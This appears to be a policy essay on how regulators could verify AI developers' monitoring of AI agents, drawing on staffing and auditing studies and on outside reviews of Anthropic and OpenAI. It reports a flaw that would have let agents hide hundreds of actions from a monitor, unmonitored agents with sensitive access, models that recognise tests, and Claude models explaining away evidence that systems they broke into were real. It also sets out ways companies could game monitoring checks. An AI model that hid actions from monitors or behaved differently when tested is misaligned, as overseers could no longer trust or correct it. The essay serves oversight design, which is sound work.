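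The best-known rule on staffing numbers is California's, which since 2004 has limited how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. Aiken and colleagues (2010) surveyed 22,336 nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They estimated that with California's ratios, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer. Other differences between hospitals with many nurses and hospitals with few could also have affected the death rates.

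Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012) used a stronger design, comparing hospitals that already met the ratios with hospitals that had to hire, before and after the law took effect. The hospitals that had to hire reduced the number of patients per nurse, but their measured patient safety did not improve relative to the others. The safety measures covered only some of the harm that nurses can prevent, so the study may have missed a benefit.

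Together, the two studies suggest that regulators can make employers meet a staffing number, but should not assume that meeting it will achieve the intended result. For AI monitoring, a regulator would have to count the reviewers and test what they catch.

### What outside reviewers have found at AI companies

METR's reviews are the main public evidence on whether outsiders can check a frontier developer's practices. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

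Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A regulator who saw only the published version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, which is a strong argument for giving regulators access to internal documents.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from a document that Anthropic had written, so they could not have learned whether anyone answers alerts at night. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

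Reviewers can find flaws by testing a system directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

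Reviewers with access to the underlying data can also find errors that don't appear in a summary. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion about risk only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Preparing for a review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering material to share with METR found records the company's first search had missed. These records contained the fourth break-in.

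Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in one of its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company presumably believed the filter worked. Regularly testing the filter with requests it should block might have revealed the gap within days.

### Evaluators inside companies

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although they do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions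 in public without revealing the removed material.

The ban on customer data may prevent METR from judging how well investigators handle misuse alerts, because those alerts often contain what a customer typed. A government inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could reasonably have wider access.

Redactions should cause less trouble for checks on staffing than they did for METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The number of alerts the night shift missed would not help a rival train a model, but it could help an attacker choose when to strike, so a regulator might publish such figures only after the company has fixed the problem.

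Critics doubt that METR's team of six is enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of established practice. METR's team could just about keep one person on site at all hours, with nobody left for other work.

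The shortage is partly one of expertise, because few people understand both how to attack a monitor and how models behave when they suspect a test, and developers want to hire the same people. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But much of the checking of operating practice needs no rare skills. An ordinary inspector can compare a rota with login records or time a drill, so regulators should save the experts for designing the tests and examining the monitors.

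### Who pays the auditor

The best experiment on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

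Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements mattered most. Particles in smoke are also easier to measure than how attentive staff are. An auditor who wanted to please an AI company would find it easier to describe a weak night shift as adequate than to misreport a number that someone else might measure again.

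AI auditing currently resembles the old Gujarat system more than the new one, because under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including that they should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. A consulting company that Anthropic pays has trouble meeting the second condition.

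METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations, although developers give it access to models and free computing credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Gyges (2026) still argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in the same position would have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

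Social ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings about Anthropic. The objection about authority is stronger, because a company can withdraw voluntary access just when an evaluator is about to find something serious. A law could prevent this by giving evaluators a right of access.

Companies can still pay for inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors. The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the staff. An AI law could similarly charge developers a fee and let the regulator assign and rotate evaluators.

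### Four measures for the reviewer example

A regulator could check the company with the AI agents using four measures, most of which need little more than logs and a clock.

| Measure | How the company could game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent actions that reach the monitor | Run some agents on a contractor's computers | Cover contractors, and compare with records of computer use |
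| Share of planted dangerous actions stopped, by shift | Warn staff, or block everything during the test | Plant actions all year, and include harmless ones |
| Share of alerts decided before the action goes ahead | Close alerts without reading them, or make the monitor less sensitive | Record the time spent on each, and log changes to the monitor |
| Minutes from a severe alert until the agent can no longer act | Add staff on the day of a drill | Choose the time at random, without notice |

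The first measure to check is the share of actions that reach the monitor, because the other measures cover only the agents that the company monitors. Anthropic's August risk report covered a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list of *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Such agents trigger no alerts, so the alert logs would show no problem. An inspector can find them by comparing the monitor's records with the records of the computers the agents run on.

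The regulator should publish the results of tests with planted actions separately for each shift. Suppose a company's day and evening shifts stop 95% of planted actions and its night shift stops 40%. The average is 77%, so the company would pass a rule that required 75% overall, even though its night shift misses more than half.

The evaluator must run enough tests to tell whether a shift's low score reflects poor performance or chance. Planting enough actions to raise ten extra alerts a day would add 1% to the reviewers' work and give about 100 results for each shift after a month. If one shift stopped 80 out of 100, its true rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. To count actions that the monitor missed, the evaluator would need a separate record of everything planted.

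A reviewer who blocked every alert without reading it would get a perfect score on the planted alerts. Harmless test cases catch this, because a careful reviewer would not block them. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests, particularly if the company uses AI to read alerts, since recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Evaluators could reduce this risk by building test cases from real past alerts with the details changed.

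Alert logs would immediately show that the nine-to-five team's reviewers decided two-thirds of their cases after the action had gone ahead. They can also show when reviewers rush. A reviewer who reads 200 alerts in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each. Someone who closed 200 in one hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each and probably did not read them. But time spent is only a rough guide, because a reviewer can leave an alert open while doing something else.

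Drills at random times quickly reveal gaps in staffing. If nobody is on duty for eight hours of every 24, each drill has a one in three chance of falling in the gap. With four drills a year, the chance that all of them miss it is about 20%, and with twelve it is less than 1%. Each drill should run until the agent can no longer act, because otherwise a company could pass by having someone at home acknowledge the alert and do nothing more.

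thezvi argues that people who are determined to game a rule can always find a way, which is probably true of each of these measures alone. It is harder to cheat on all four, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. If the company made its monitor less sensitive, fewer alerts would go unread, but the monitor would miss more of the planted actions. If it told reviewers to work faster, they would decide more alerts in time but would stop fewer of the planted ones. A company could still cheat by falsifying its logs, so evaluators need their own copies, and staff need a safe way to report it.

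Planted tests can lead a reviewer to dismiss a real attack as another test. Claude models made a similar mistake when they explained away evidence that the systems they were breaking into were real. The company should therefore tell reviewers that tests happen, but confirm that an alert was a test only after they have decided how to respond. Evaluators should also run the planted actions on dummy files and accounts, so that a missed test harms nobody.
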